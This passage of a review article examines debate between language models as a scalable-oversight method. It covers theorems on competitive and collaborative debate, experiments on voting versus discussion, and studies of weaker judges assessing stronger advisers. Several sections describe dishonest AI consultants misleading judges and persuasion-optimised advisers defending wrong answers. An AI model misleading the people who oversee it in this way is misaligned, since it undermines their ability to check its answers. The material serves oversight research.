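| Competitive | The chance that the judge picks its answer | The worst one for the judge |
| Consensus-seeking | The chance that the two answers match | The best one for the judge |
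| Collaborative | The information its message adds about the true answer | The best one for the judge |

Writing J for the judge's decision rule and e for the equilibrium, the error rates of competitive and collaborative debate are:

V(competitive) = min over J, max over e, of P(judge is wrong)

V(collaborative) = min over J, min over e, of P(judge is wrong)

The first proposition states that V(competitive) = R₀. The error rate can't exceed R₀ because the judge can always ignore the debate, and it can't fall below R₀ in a babbling equilibrium because the messages carry no information.

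For the second proposition, Chen, Niu and colleagues treat a consensus-seeking discussion as a filter that keeps only what both agents accept. An ideal reader can't judge better without the discarded text, and judges worse if the disagreement in it would have changed the verdict, as B's doubt about the manager's authority might.

According to the third proposition, collaborative debate does at least as well as no debate, since the judge can again ignore it, and strictly better if the messages carry new information. Together the propositions produce the ranking:

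V(collaborative) ≤ V(consensus-seeking) ≤ R₀ = V(competitive)

Part of this ranking follows from the definitions. Consensus-seeking agents also have a useless equilibrium, in which both always answer "the café owes it" and collect their full payoff for agreeing. If the definition took the worst case here too, consensus would do no better than R₀. Competitive debate would do better if the agents had documents the judge could check. A judge who gives each document its proper weight then reaches 60 per cent in the invoice case, and A has no reason to babble when it could show the email. So with verifiable evidence and the same worst-case standard, competition would beat consensus. The proof that competition is useless assumes that debaters can say anything, which is realistic for some systems but not for others.

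For collaborative debate, the payoff matters more than the choice of equilibrium. An agent rewarded for adding information about the true answer will add any it has. This assumes that the agents are motivated to add information, and a prompt asking two models to seek the truth doesn't guarantee that they are. The payoff also doesn't require honesty, because an ideal judge can reverse the answers of an agent that is reliably wrong and learn as much from it as from one that is reliably right.

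Two steps in the argument are also weaker than they look. The proof ranks collaboration above consensus by comparing the full set of messages with a filtered version of it, but agents with different aims would write different messages. The third proposition, that there is a strict improvement whenever the messages carry any information, isn't always true. Suppose the judge starts at 75 per cent for the painter, and the debate is equally likely to move that to 60 or to 90. The judge has learned something but rules for the painter either way, and is wrong a quarter of the time, as before.

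Chen, Niu and colleagues describe the result on competition as a worst case, and accept that competitive debate has informed judges in other researchers' experiments. Read as a worst case, the proposition is a useful warning that the wish to win guarantees nothing by itself. It doesn't establish that competition usually fails, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### A theorem about weak judges

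*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defends a similar form of collaboration. Two advisers start with different answers, one of which is right. In each turn they look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends with both advisers right, both wrong (an agreement trap) or still split. In the competitive debate used for comparison, neither adviser may switch, so the judge always has to choose between them.

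If the judge accepts nearly every agreement, the accuracy of the collaborative version is approximately:

accuracy ≈ P(both right) + q × P(still split)

Here q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two conflicting answers. The formula implies one of the paper's theorems, that the judge's ability hardly matters if the advisers nearly always agree in the end. Suppose both advisers are right in 65 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 31 per cent and they disagree in 4 per cent. A judge who guesses would be right in 67 per cent of cases, and a perfect judge in 69 per cent. The method compensates for a weak judge but makes little use of a strong one, who would still accept the wrong answer in the 31 per cent of cases where both advisers are wrong.

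By Theorem 3, collaboration is at least as accurate as debate when the judge is sufficiently weak and the advisers are "reasonably calibrated".

In this model, a judge's ability means the ability to answer the question unaided. As that ability falls to zero, q falls to one half, whatever the transcript contains, so a judge who can't solve the problem can only guess between the arguments. This assumption rules out the whole case for debate, which is that a judge who couldn't answer a question alone might still recognise a refuted step.

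The assumption about the advisers uses what Jiang and colleagues call a calibration score:

β = average of (Z − p)²

Z is 1 if the adviser's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p is a confidence between 0 and 1. An adviser is wrong with probability at most 4β, by a lemma, so both advisers are right with probability at least 1 − 8β. A judge who guesses gets half of all debates right, so this bound favours collaboration only if β is below 1/16.

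A perfectly calibrated adviser can still score above 1/16. One who is 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time scores 0.24. By the lemma, a score below 1/16 means that each adviser ends up wrong less than a quarter of the time. So the theorem assumes that the advisers are mostly right by the end, and concludes that copying them is more accurate than guessing at random.

The lemma's definition of p is also a problem. The paper defines p as the adviser's confidence in the correct answer, so an adviser who is always certain of the wrong answer and sticks to it has p = 0 and Z = 0, which is a perfect score. The lemma holds if p is instead the adviser's confidence in its own answer, provided p is at least one half. The researchers compute the score this way in their experiments, but they convert "high" confidence to 0.75, so even an adviser who was always right and always highly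 confident would score 0.25², or 1/16. The scores they report for different types of move range from 0.068 to 0.549, all above 1/16. This bound therefore can't explain the advantage that collaboration had in those experiments.

### What opposition needs

Checkable evidence matters most, because it determines whether a contest resembles Milgrom and Roberts's model or cheap talk. In a language-model debate, this evidence could be exact quotations that the harness compares with the source, calculations that it reruns, or citations that it looks up. Both debaters need access to the evidence, or at least a reason to suspect that it exists.

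The judge must also be competent, though less so than an investigator working alone. An opponent can produce a missing document or point out a false step in an argument, but the judge must still recognise that the document is real and the step is false. A judge who is swayed mainly by confidence gains little from hearing both sides when both sound confident.

Even honest evidence can mislead when the advocates are unequal. If the painter collects twenty quotes for the plaster and the café only two, the painter's highest and the café's lowest will average about €1,643, although the typical price is €1,500. The same happens when one debater runs on a stronger model or has notes from a thousand cases. A judge could correct for this if they knew how hard each side had searched, but a transcript usually doesn't show that.

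Honest motives matter most when the judge can't check what the agents say. If agents want the judge to reach the truth, they can share a hunch or admit a doubt that no document would settle, and the judge has reason to believe them. The judge has no such reason to believe opponents, because each would say the same thing whether or not it was true. In theory, cooperation therefore has the advantage on questions of unverifiable judgement, if the agents are trying to be truthful, and opposition has the advantage on questions with documents, where it can work without that trust. An experiment could test this by giving the same agents the same disputes and varying only whether the judge can read the documents.

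## Discussion among equals: how much disagreement helps

In most experiments on debate, the agents are equally well informed. They read the same exam question, none of them has a document to hide or reveal, and the final answer comes from a vote or from a judge about as capable as they are. (Debates before a judge who knows less than the debaters raise different problems.)

### Two designs from 2023

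Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the cooperative design in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, restate the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer the question separately and give their reasons.
2. Each agent reads the others' responses, which the prompt describes as "additional advice", and gives an updated answer. This step can repeat.
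3. After the last round, the most common answer wins.

Despite the title, this is a consensus-seeking discussion.

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) used an adversarial design. They had noticed that a model asked to review its own answer usually keeps it, even when it is wrong, and they hoped an opponent would prevent this. One agent answers the question, and a second is prompted to disagree, explain why and give its own answer. After each round, a judge agent either settles on an answer or continues the debate, for up to three rounds.

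One of their questions was how many times a small circle turns when it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is four. The small circle turns three times because the large circumference is three times as long, and once more because it travels around the large circle. The extra turn is easy to miss. In the printed example, the model reviewed its answer of three and expressed confidence in it, whereas the opposing agent found the extra turn.

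On 200 such trick questions, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0 per cent alone, 27.5 per cent when it reviewed its own work, 29.5 per cent with self-consistency and 37.0 per cent with the opposed agents. GPT-4 scored 51.0 per cent alone, so switching to a better model raised the score by 25 points, compared with 11 points for adding an opponent.

Liang and colleagues also varied how strongly the prompt demanded disagreement, using Chinese sentences that a literal translation gets wrong. Some pressure to disagree improved the translations. The strictest instruction, to disagree on every point, made the debaters disagree 98.8 per cent of the time but did not give the best results. Liang and colleagues suspect that such debaters argue to win and stop looking for the truth. The translations got worse when the researchers forced the agents to continue past the point where the judge would have stopped them.

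Trick questions favour an agent told to disagree. GPT-3.5's own answers to them were wrong 74 per cent of the time, so an opponent that objected to every answer would usually have been right to object. On ordinary questions, where the first answer is mostly right, the same instruction should do more harm than good.

### Agreement by percentage

Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Should we be going MAD?*, in effect tested this by running both designs on GPT-3.5 alongside several methods without debate. On MedQA's medical licensing questions, the opposed agents came last, scoring 58 per cent in their best configuration, against 60 for a single agent, 60 for self-consistency, 64 for the discussion of Du and colleagues and 65 for a simplified version of Medprompt. Averaged over all the tests, the opposed agents' final answers were less accurate than the first agent's answer before anyone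 objected.

The researchers then added the sentence "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time" to the prompt and varied X from 0 to 100 on 376 medical questions. High agreement improved the opposed-agent method by about 15 per cent and the cooperative discussion by about 5 per cent, while a system called ChatEval hardly changed. With X at 90, the opposed-agent method went from the worst on MedQA to the best, ahead of Medprompt and self-consistency.

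The pattern reversed on Liang and colleagues' trick arithmetic questions, where agents that disagreed more did better. This fits the explanation that disagreement helps when the first answer is usually wrong, although Smit and colleagues used only 50 of these questions. The 90 per cent setting that was best for medical questions carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B, so it does not suit every model.

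Why would an opponent who mostly agrees be more useful than one who always objects? Suppose the first answer is right 60 per cent of the time. If the second agent objects to everything, its objection is no evidence of a mistake. The answer is still 60 per cent likely to be right, and only the quality of the reasons could change that. Now suppose the agent objects to 5 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. When it does object, the chance that the first answer is right falls to 27 per cent:

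0.6 × 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20) = 0.27

A prompt that permits only occasional dissent may work because the model then objects only when it sees an actual mistake. This is a guess, since Smit and colleagues report how often the agents agreed but not whether the remaining objections were better founded. Their experiment does show that the effect of telling agents to disagree depends on the task, because the same instruction helped on questions designed to mislead and hurt on medical ones.

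### Why talking may add nothing to a vote

Using a simple model of discussion, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that voting accounts for most of the gain that other researchers attribute to debate.

In this model, an agent assigns a weight to each possible answer. Its belief p is the share of the total weight that is on the correct answer, and this is also the chance that it gives that answer. After reading the group's answers, including its own, the agent adds one unit of weight for each answer it has read:

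p(t) = (A(t−1) × p(t−1) + c(t)) / (A(t−1) + n)

Here A is the agent's total weight before the round, n is the number of answers it reads and c is how many of them are correct. If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of c is n × p(t−1). Substituting this gives

E[p(t)] = (A × p(t−1) + n × p(t−1)) / (A + n) = p(t−1)

So the agent's expected belief after the discussion equals its belief before. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. A classic example is the mix of colours in an urn when someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The mix can drift a long way, but nobody can predict in which direction.

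Suppose three agents discuss whether the café owes its painter the money, and the correct answer is yes. Each agent starts with a weight of 3 on yes and 2 on no, so it gives yes a probability of 60 per cent. Each agent then reads all three answers, which raises its total weight from 5 to 8.

| Correct answers among the three | Probability, per cent | Belief afterwards, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | 37.5 |
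| 1 | 28.8 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 43.2 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 75.0 |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60 per cent. A majority vote on the opening answers is right 64.8 per cent of the time, since it needs only two of the three agents to be right. If the agents talk for one round before they vote, the vote is right 64.2 per cent of the time. The discussion makes the agents slightly more alike, and a vote corrects fewer mistakes when the voters share them.

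Adding agents makes the vote more accurate still. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough group is almost certain to vote for the right answer as long as each agent is more likely to give that answer than any other, even if it does so much less than half the time.

The most doubtful assumption in the theorem about discussion is that agents only count each other's answers. In the model, an agent who points to the clause naming the manager has no more influence than one who simply asserts that the café must pay. Real agents also read each other's reasons. If good reasons persuade more often than bad ones, discussion raises the expected belief in the right answer, which is the only reason to have agents discuss.

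The agents must also be equally good on average. When a strong agent reads the answers of weaker ones, the model predicts that the strong agent's belief in the right answer falls while theirs rises. Choi and colleagues extend the result to mixed groups by following the group's collective belief. Real agents may also give a majority more weight than a simple count would, which pushes the group towards whichever answer is ahead.

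Voting works only when the right answer is the most popular one. If there are two possible answers and each agent independently picks the right one 40 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three agents is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. Agents usually get trick questions wrong, so on those questions an opponent is more useful than another voter.

Choi and colleagues compared voting with discussion in groups of five agents on seven tests. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1 per cent, a vote on the opening answers 76.9 per cent, and two rounds of discussion followed by a vote 73.8 per cent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 72.4 and 69.3 per cent. Voting alone used a third as many calls as discussion, so its lead would probably be larger if both methods used the same number of calls.

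Simple arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between voting and discussion. On that test, Qwen scored 81 per cent alone and 99 per cent with a vote, but only 76 per cent after two rounds of discussion and 67 per cent after three. Convergence alone could explain a drop to about the 81 per cent that one agent scored, but the fall to 67 suggests that the agents also talked each other out of correct answers. Without the arithmetic test, Qwen does about equally well with discussion (73.4 per cent) and a vote (73.2 per cent), while Llama still scores 2.5 points higher with a vote.

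The researchers also tried to steer the discussion towards correct answers. In one version, agents had to keep the right answer once they found it, which raised accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50.0 to 68.3 per cent. This method requires an answer key. A practical substitute had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It raised the average accuracy of two-round discussion from 73.3 to 76.3 per cent, still slightly below a vote without discussion.

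### Giving in to the group

Wynn and colleagues studied how agents respond to each other's answers. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed. The groups answered common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The researchers compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion.

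Discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on common-sense questions and for seven on general knowledge, but rose for six in mathematics. Many of the changes are small compared with their margins of error, and the groups share models and questions, so the consistency across groups is stronger evidence than any single figure. The largest loss was on general knowledge, where the accuracy of a group of two Mistral agents and one Llama agent fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent.

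On the same test, a group with one agent from each of the three models improved the most, from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent. But GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 82.6 per cent, so a user with access to all three models would have done much better to ask only GPT-4o-mini.

Across the experiment, agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They did so most readily when no other agent shared their answer. This conformity is not always harmful. In the debates that Li, Liu and Yuen replayed, discussion moved more majorities from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

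Wynn and colleagues told agents that their goal was to maximise a payoff of 1 for each correct answer and 0 otherwise. The instruction did not make them less likely to give in when they were right, and in many cases they abandoned more correct answers. The theory of collaborative debate assumes that agents aim to add true information, but putting a similar aim in the prompt did not make these agents behave that way.

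### What an opponent adds at a similar cost

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-consistency with both 2023 designs on 13 tests, seven of them text-only. The table gives the average accuracy on the text-only tests in per cent.

| Model | One plain answer | Self-consistency | Cooperative discussion | Opposed agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 38.2 |
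| InternLM3-8B | 60.3 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.2 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.3 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.7 | 60.1 |

Cooperative discussion beat self-consistency with four of the five models, and by an average of 0.6 points across all five. The small lead in the table may come from extra computation. Self-consistency used five samples, while the discussion had three agents and two rounds. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, the discussion used as many tokens as 6 + 6r samples, or between 6 and 12.

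The opposed agents did worse than one plain answer with every model. With Qwen2.5-7B, they scored 40.6 per cent on competition mathematics, against 75.0 per cent for a plain answer. However, the benchmark compares complete systems, which also differ in how they reach a final answer. Three agents vote in the discussion, whereas a judge picks the answer in the opposed design. A drop that large may be due as much to a judge that can't follow the mathematics as to the opposition between the agents. The three-way comparison by Chen, Niu and colleagues addresses the effect of the agents' aims more directly.

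The benchmark also includes a setup that creates variety without assigning sides, by requiring each agent to use a different reasoning method. On text, this did worse than ordinary discussion with all five models. On questions with images, it had the highest average of any setup for all five models tested, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. This may be because agents using different methods notice different things in a picture, while a short text contains less that they could overlook.

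Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 failed debates to find out why they failed. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer, but it was not chosen as the final answer. Most of these failures therefore came from a shared mistake rather than from a correct agent giving in to the majority. Encouraging agents to tolerate dissent does not help in such cases, because no agent has a reason to disagree.

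Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, used one model, Pangu-7B, for every role and added a useful condition called reflection. A reasoner answers, and a reviser criticises the answer and then corrects it. There is criticism but nobody has to defend anything. These are the scores in per cent when the model answered without lengthy reasoning of its own:

| Test | One answer | Reflection | Cooperative discussion | Opposed agents |
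|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM-Hard) | 61.7 | 67.8 | 62.1 | 48.4 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 86.9 | 91.8 | 90.3 | 82.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.2 | 89.0 | 85.4 | 78.7 |

Reflection beat discussion on all three tests, and the opposed agents again did worse than a single answer. On the science questions, for which Li, Yu and colleagues report token use, the opposed agents also used the most tokens on average, while reflection used few. Criticism clearly helped here, but it worked better without an opponent committed to a side. This result is in tension with Liang and colleagues' finding that self-review hardly helps. The newer model may be better at reviewing its work, or ordinary questions may require less outside challenge than trick ones.

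Working with other agents helped Pangu-7B less when it could reason at length before answering. Discussion raised its science score by 1.5 points, and reflection lowered its programming score by 4.3 points. Models in 2026 routinely reason this way, so gains measured on older models that answer immediately probably overstate how much discussion helps today.

### Puzzles in which a mistake shows

The strongest evidence that discussion can do more than a vote comes from logic puzzles. In Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, agents used characters' statements about each other to work out which were knights (who always tell the truth), knaves (who always lie) or spies (who may do either). Usually three agents took part. Each proposed a full solution, then they debated one character at a time, and each agent could revise its view of that character after the debate. At the end,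 a majority vote decided each role, and GPT-5 settled ties.

| Puzzles solved completely, per cent | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote before discussion | 17.3 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Vote after discussion | 69.3 | 46.7 | 36.0 |
| Average agent before discussion | 35.3 | 27.1 | 22.7 |
| Average agent after discussion | 77.1 | 55.6 | 44.9 |

The tie-breaker cannot explain all of this, because the agents' own solutions also became about twice as accurate. Under the martingale model, their accuracy should on average have stayed the same. It probably rose because an agent can check a proposed solution against the statements. If one agent calls Rachel a knight, another can show that her statement would then be false. Such an argument deserves more weight than a vote alone, and the agents seem to have given it more weight.

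Before the discussion, the vote did worse than the average agent, probably because weak agents outvoted a strong one in the mixed teams. Discussion let the strong agent explain its reasoning. Wu and colleagues find that the ability of the strongest agent largely limits what a team can achieve, so asking that agent alone might have worked about as well. They also don't compare discussion with a lone agent given the same amount of compute. Such an agent might have made some of the same corrections by rechecking the puzzle one character at a time.

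Disagreement at the start predicted higher accuracy. In a regression over 745 puzzles, teams without a clear majority in their opening solutions finished with 8.5 percentage points more of the roles correct, after adjustment for starting accuracy, puzzle size and other factors. Extra rounds of discussion made no significant difference. The agents disagreed because they had reasoned differently, not because they had been told to.

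An early majority was much harder to shift. Agents in a correct majority were still right after the discussion more than 97 per cent of the time. When the majority was wrong, gemini-2.5-flash moved to the right answer in 34.4 per cent of cases, while in one team the weaker gemini-2.5-flash-lite did so in only 3.6 per cent. These rare reversals had the strongest positive association with final accuracy.

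### Disagreement that nobody has voiced

If two agents independently give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so they have an error to find. If an agent disagrees because its prompt tells it to, the other agent's answer may be correct and the objection invented. Real disagreement is therefore a better reason to continue a discussion than assigned opposition, although cooperating agents may not know that they disagree.

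Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Alignment*, give the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer to learn Torch before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, the modern version, but the lead meant an older one based on the language Lua. Their conversation contains no sign of conflict, and both would sincerely say no if asked whether they disagreed.

Liu and colleagues' solution is to have a separate model, the prober, read the conversation and write multiple-choice questions about it. The participants answer separately, and different answers reveal a possible disagreement without any agent having to play devil's advocate. In the café dispute, two agents might agree that the painter needs written approval and discuss it no further. The prober could then ask whether only the owner may give that approval or the manager may too, and their answers would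 show whether they mean the same thing.

The researchers trained a small model, IoA-Prober-8B, to write such questions. They also tried it on 18 real work meetings, where it found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that participants had not voiced but confirmed when asked. They tested agents on difficult programming tasks (BigCodeBench-Hard) and on HiddenBench, which requires agents to share information spread among them. The agents ran on Qwen3-8B and continued their discussion when a disagreement was detected.

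| Tasks solved, per cent | BigCodeBench-Hard | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| Agents asked to reconsider whether they disagree | 21.0 | 26.2 |
| Questions written by Qwen3-8B | 21.6 | 27.7 |
| Questions written by GPT-5.4 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Questions written by IoA-Prober-8B | 25.0 | 35.4 |

Which disagreement the agents discussed evidently mattered more than how long they talked. On HiddenBench, the untrained Qwen3-8B prober and the trained one both prompted further discussion in 89.2 per cent of cases and led to a similar number of extra rounds (1.57 and 1.74). Yet accuracy rose by 3.1 points with the untrained prober and by 10.8 with the trained one. The sample is small, though. The percentages all fit a test of 65 tasks, which would make the trained prober's gain seven tasks.

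HiddenBench also differs from the exam questions in the other experiments because its agents start with different information, so they have more to gain from finding out where they differ than agents who all start with the same information. The programming result is closer to a discussion among equals, and the gain there was smaller. Liu and colleagues did not include an assigned opponent, so their experiment shows that bringing out real disagreement helps, but not how much more it helps than a devil's advocate on the same tasks.

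The method also worked for stronger agents. With teams running on GPT-5.4, questions from the much smaller trained prober raised accuracy by 2.7 points in programming and 7.6 points on HiddenBench. The questions helped by exposing misunderstandings between the agents, since a model of that size is unlikely to have been better at the tasks than they were.

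## Debate before a judge who knows less

People often ask a chatbot questions whose answers they can't check. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), this has the structure of consultancy, with the user as the judge. Irving and colleagues proposed adding an opponent because they expected lies to be harder to defend than to refute. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether an opponent makes the judge more accurate, and the results depend on what the judge lacks.

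### From short debates to hidden stories

The first experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew a text to write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them.

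*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments, because real debaters also answer each other. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could look at the text. After reading arguments and counter-arguments, they answered correctly 72.2 per cent of the time and incorrectly 20.7 per cent of the time, and otherwise abstained. Without any arguments, they answered correctly 74.8 per cent of the time and incorrectly 17.5 per cent of the time. The difference is not statistically significant.

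Both conditions included short quotations that the writers had picked to support each answer, and the first study had already found that these quotations helped. The second experiment therefore tested whether arguments provide any further help to a judge who has the text and these quotations.

Michael and colleagues did not let the judges read the story. The debaters could read it, but could quote only 250 characters per turn to the judge from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. The platform marked these quotations as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, the judges couldn't rely on general knowledge and nearly always started close to 50 per cent confidence. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and the researchers also tested GPT-4 as a debater.

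Khan and colleagues then tried to build better AI advocates. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model without access to the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates and consultancies both lasted three rounds and had the same total word limit. The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent.

| Advisers | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
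| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 48 | 54 | 76 |

The ten-point gain with human debaters is only just significant (p = 0.04). Michael and colleagues also started collecting consultancies about four months after the first debates, so the two groups are not perfectly comparable. Khan and colleagues' result for human judges has stronger statistical support (p = 0.001 when the judges only read a transcript).

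GPT-4 probably failed to help in the earlier experiment because it argued badly. It quoted the story less than half as much as human debaters did, and 35 per cent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, so an opponent could not add much. Judges were right in 87 per cent of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74 per cent when it defended the right one.

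As Khan and colleagues selected advisers more strongly for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. In debates, the extra skill helped advisers arguing for the right answer more than those arguing for the wrong one, while in consultancies it helped those arguing for the wrong answer more.

### Why a hidden text favours debate

Suppose the judge in the café dispute can't see the file. A consultant for the café accurately quotes the clause that requires written approval for extra work. The judge could ask whether the manager ever approved anything in writing, but only if they think to, and the consultant could still evade the question. An opponent would quote the manager's email giving that approval.

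This fits the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' experiment. In 52 per cent of the mistaken verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 per cent of those after a debate, the debater arguing for the right answer had left important evidence unused.

The evidence has to be checkable, as the theory of disclosure predicts. Khan and colleagues automatically checked each quotation against the story, marked whether it matched, and told the judges to trust only verified quotations. Model judges did worse when debaters could argue but not quote. They did best when debaters could only quote, so the debaters' own words helped the wrong side more than the right one.

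Hiding the text from the judge also makes it easy for debate to look useful, because a judge without help can do little more than guess. A model judge scored 92.5 per cent when it read the story and 75.6 per cent after a debate, so giving the judge the document is better where possible. Debate is more promising when the evidence is too long for the judge to read, but these stories were short enough for a model to read in full.

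### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps a judge who has all the information but less ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, only the advisers could see a source article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge and advisers had the same material. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the advisers, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

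Debate beat consultancy throughout, but a judge can also answer without any adviser. When the article was hidden, debate beat that baseline for every judge except the weakest. On the text questions without a hidden article, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
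| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger adviser to learn from. If so, debate can help only the two judges between them in ability. Of those two, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly.

Debate's advantage over consultancy also depends on making the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Gemini Pro 1.5 chose its own answer, as in open consultancy, it was right on 88 per cent of questions with a hidden article and 84 per cent of the other text questions. On the hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after a debate in which one side chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. The opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

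Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the adviser is right. The judge's accuracy is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose that a judge who hears a single adviser answers correctly on 95 per cent of the questions the adviser gets right and 20 per cent of those the adviser gets wrong, and that adding an opponent changes these figures to 85 and 50 per cent. If the adviser is right half the time, the opponent raises the judge's overall accuracy from 57.5 to 67.5 per cent. If the adviser is right 84 per cent of the time, the opponent lowers it from 83 to about 79 per cent. With these invented figures, the opponent improves accuracy only if the adviser is right less than 75 per cent of the time.

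### A critic who may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal avoided forced positions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 test. The same model, acting as a critic, then decides whether it agrees with the answer. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the speeches, and rules on whether the answer is correct. In open consultancy, the solver defends its answer without a critic.

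The gain in the table is the difference in macro-F1 between debate and open consultancy. Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge, per cent | Gain from debate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | +14.0 |
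| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | −0.2 |

The third gain shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge, but remains significant. The last two are indistinguishable from zero.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the last two pairs, critic and judge were about equally good at this. A large lead in problem-solving ability was not enough. Qwen3.5-35B didn't help its judge despite solving 13 percentage points more of the problems, while Qwen3.5-122B helped its judge with a lead of less than 9 points.

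The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three successful pairs, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It seems to have summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

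In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. A developer who trusted the critic could therefore have used its verdict without a judge. The judge matters when the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment did not test dishonest critics. Because the critic was free to agree, these gains are better evidence for independent checking than for assigned opposition.

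### Judges who start with an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges had no prior opinions about the stories, but most people have opinions about vaccines or masks, which an adviser could exploit. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims before and after talking to one or two GPT-4o advisers, which had reference sources to cite.

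Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, 61.4 per cent before and 60.0 per cent after. For people with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

A lone consultant did the most harm to people who had started with the right answer. When the consultant argued against a correct initial answer, participants with mainstream views kept that answer in only 39.5 per cent of sessions, whereas in debates one of the debaters always defended it.

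In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific topics that few people know well. Each topic has a true and a false general statement. For one topic, the two statements are that humans have built reliable supersonic aircraft and that they have not. Each topic also has ten narrower questions, each with two possible answers. One asks whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, or funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

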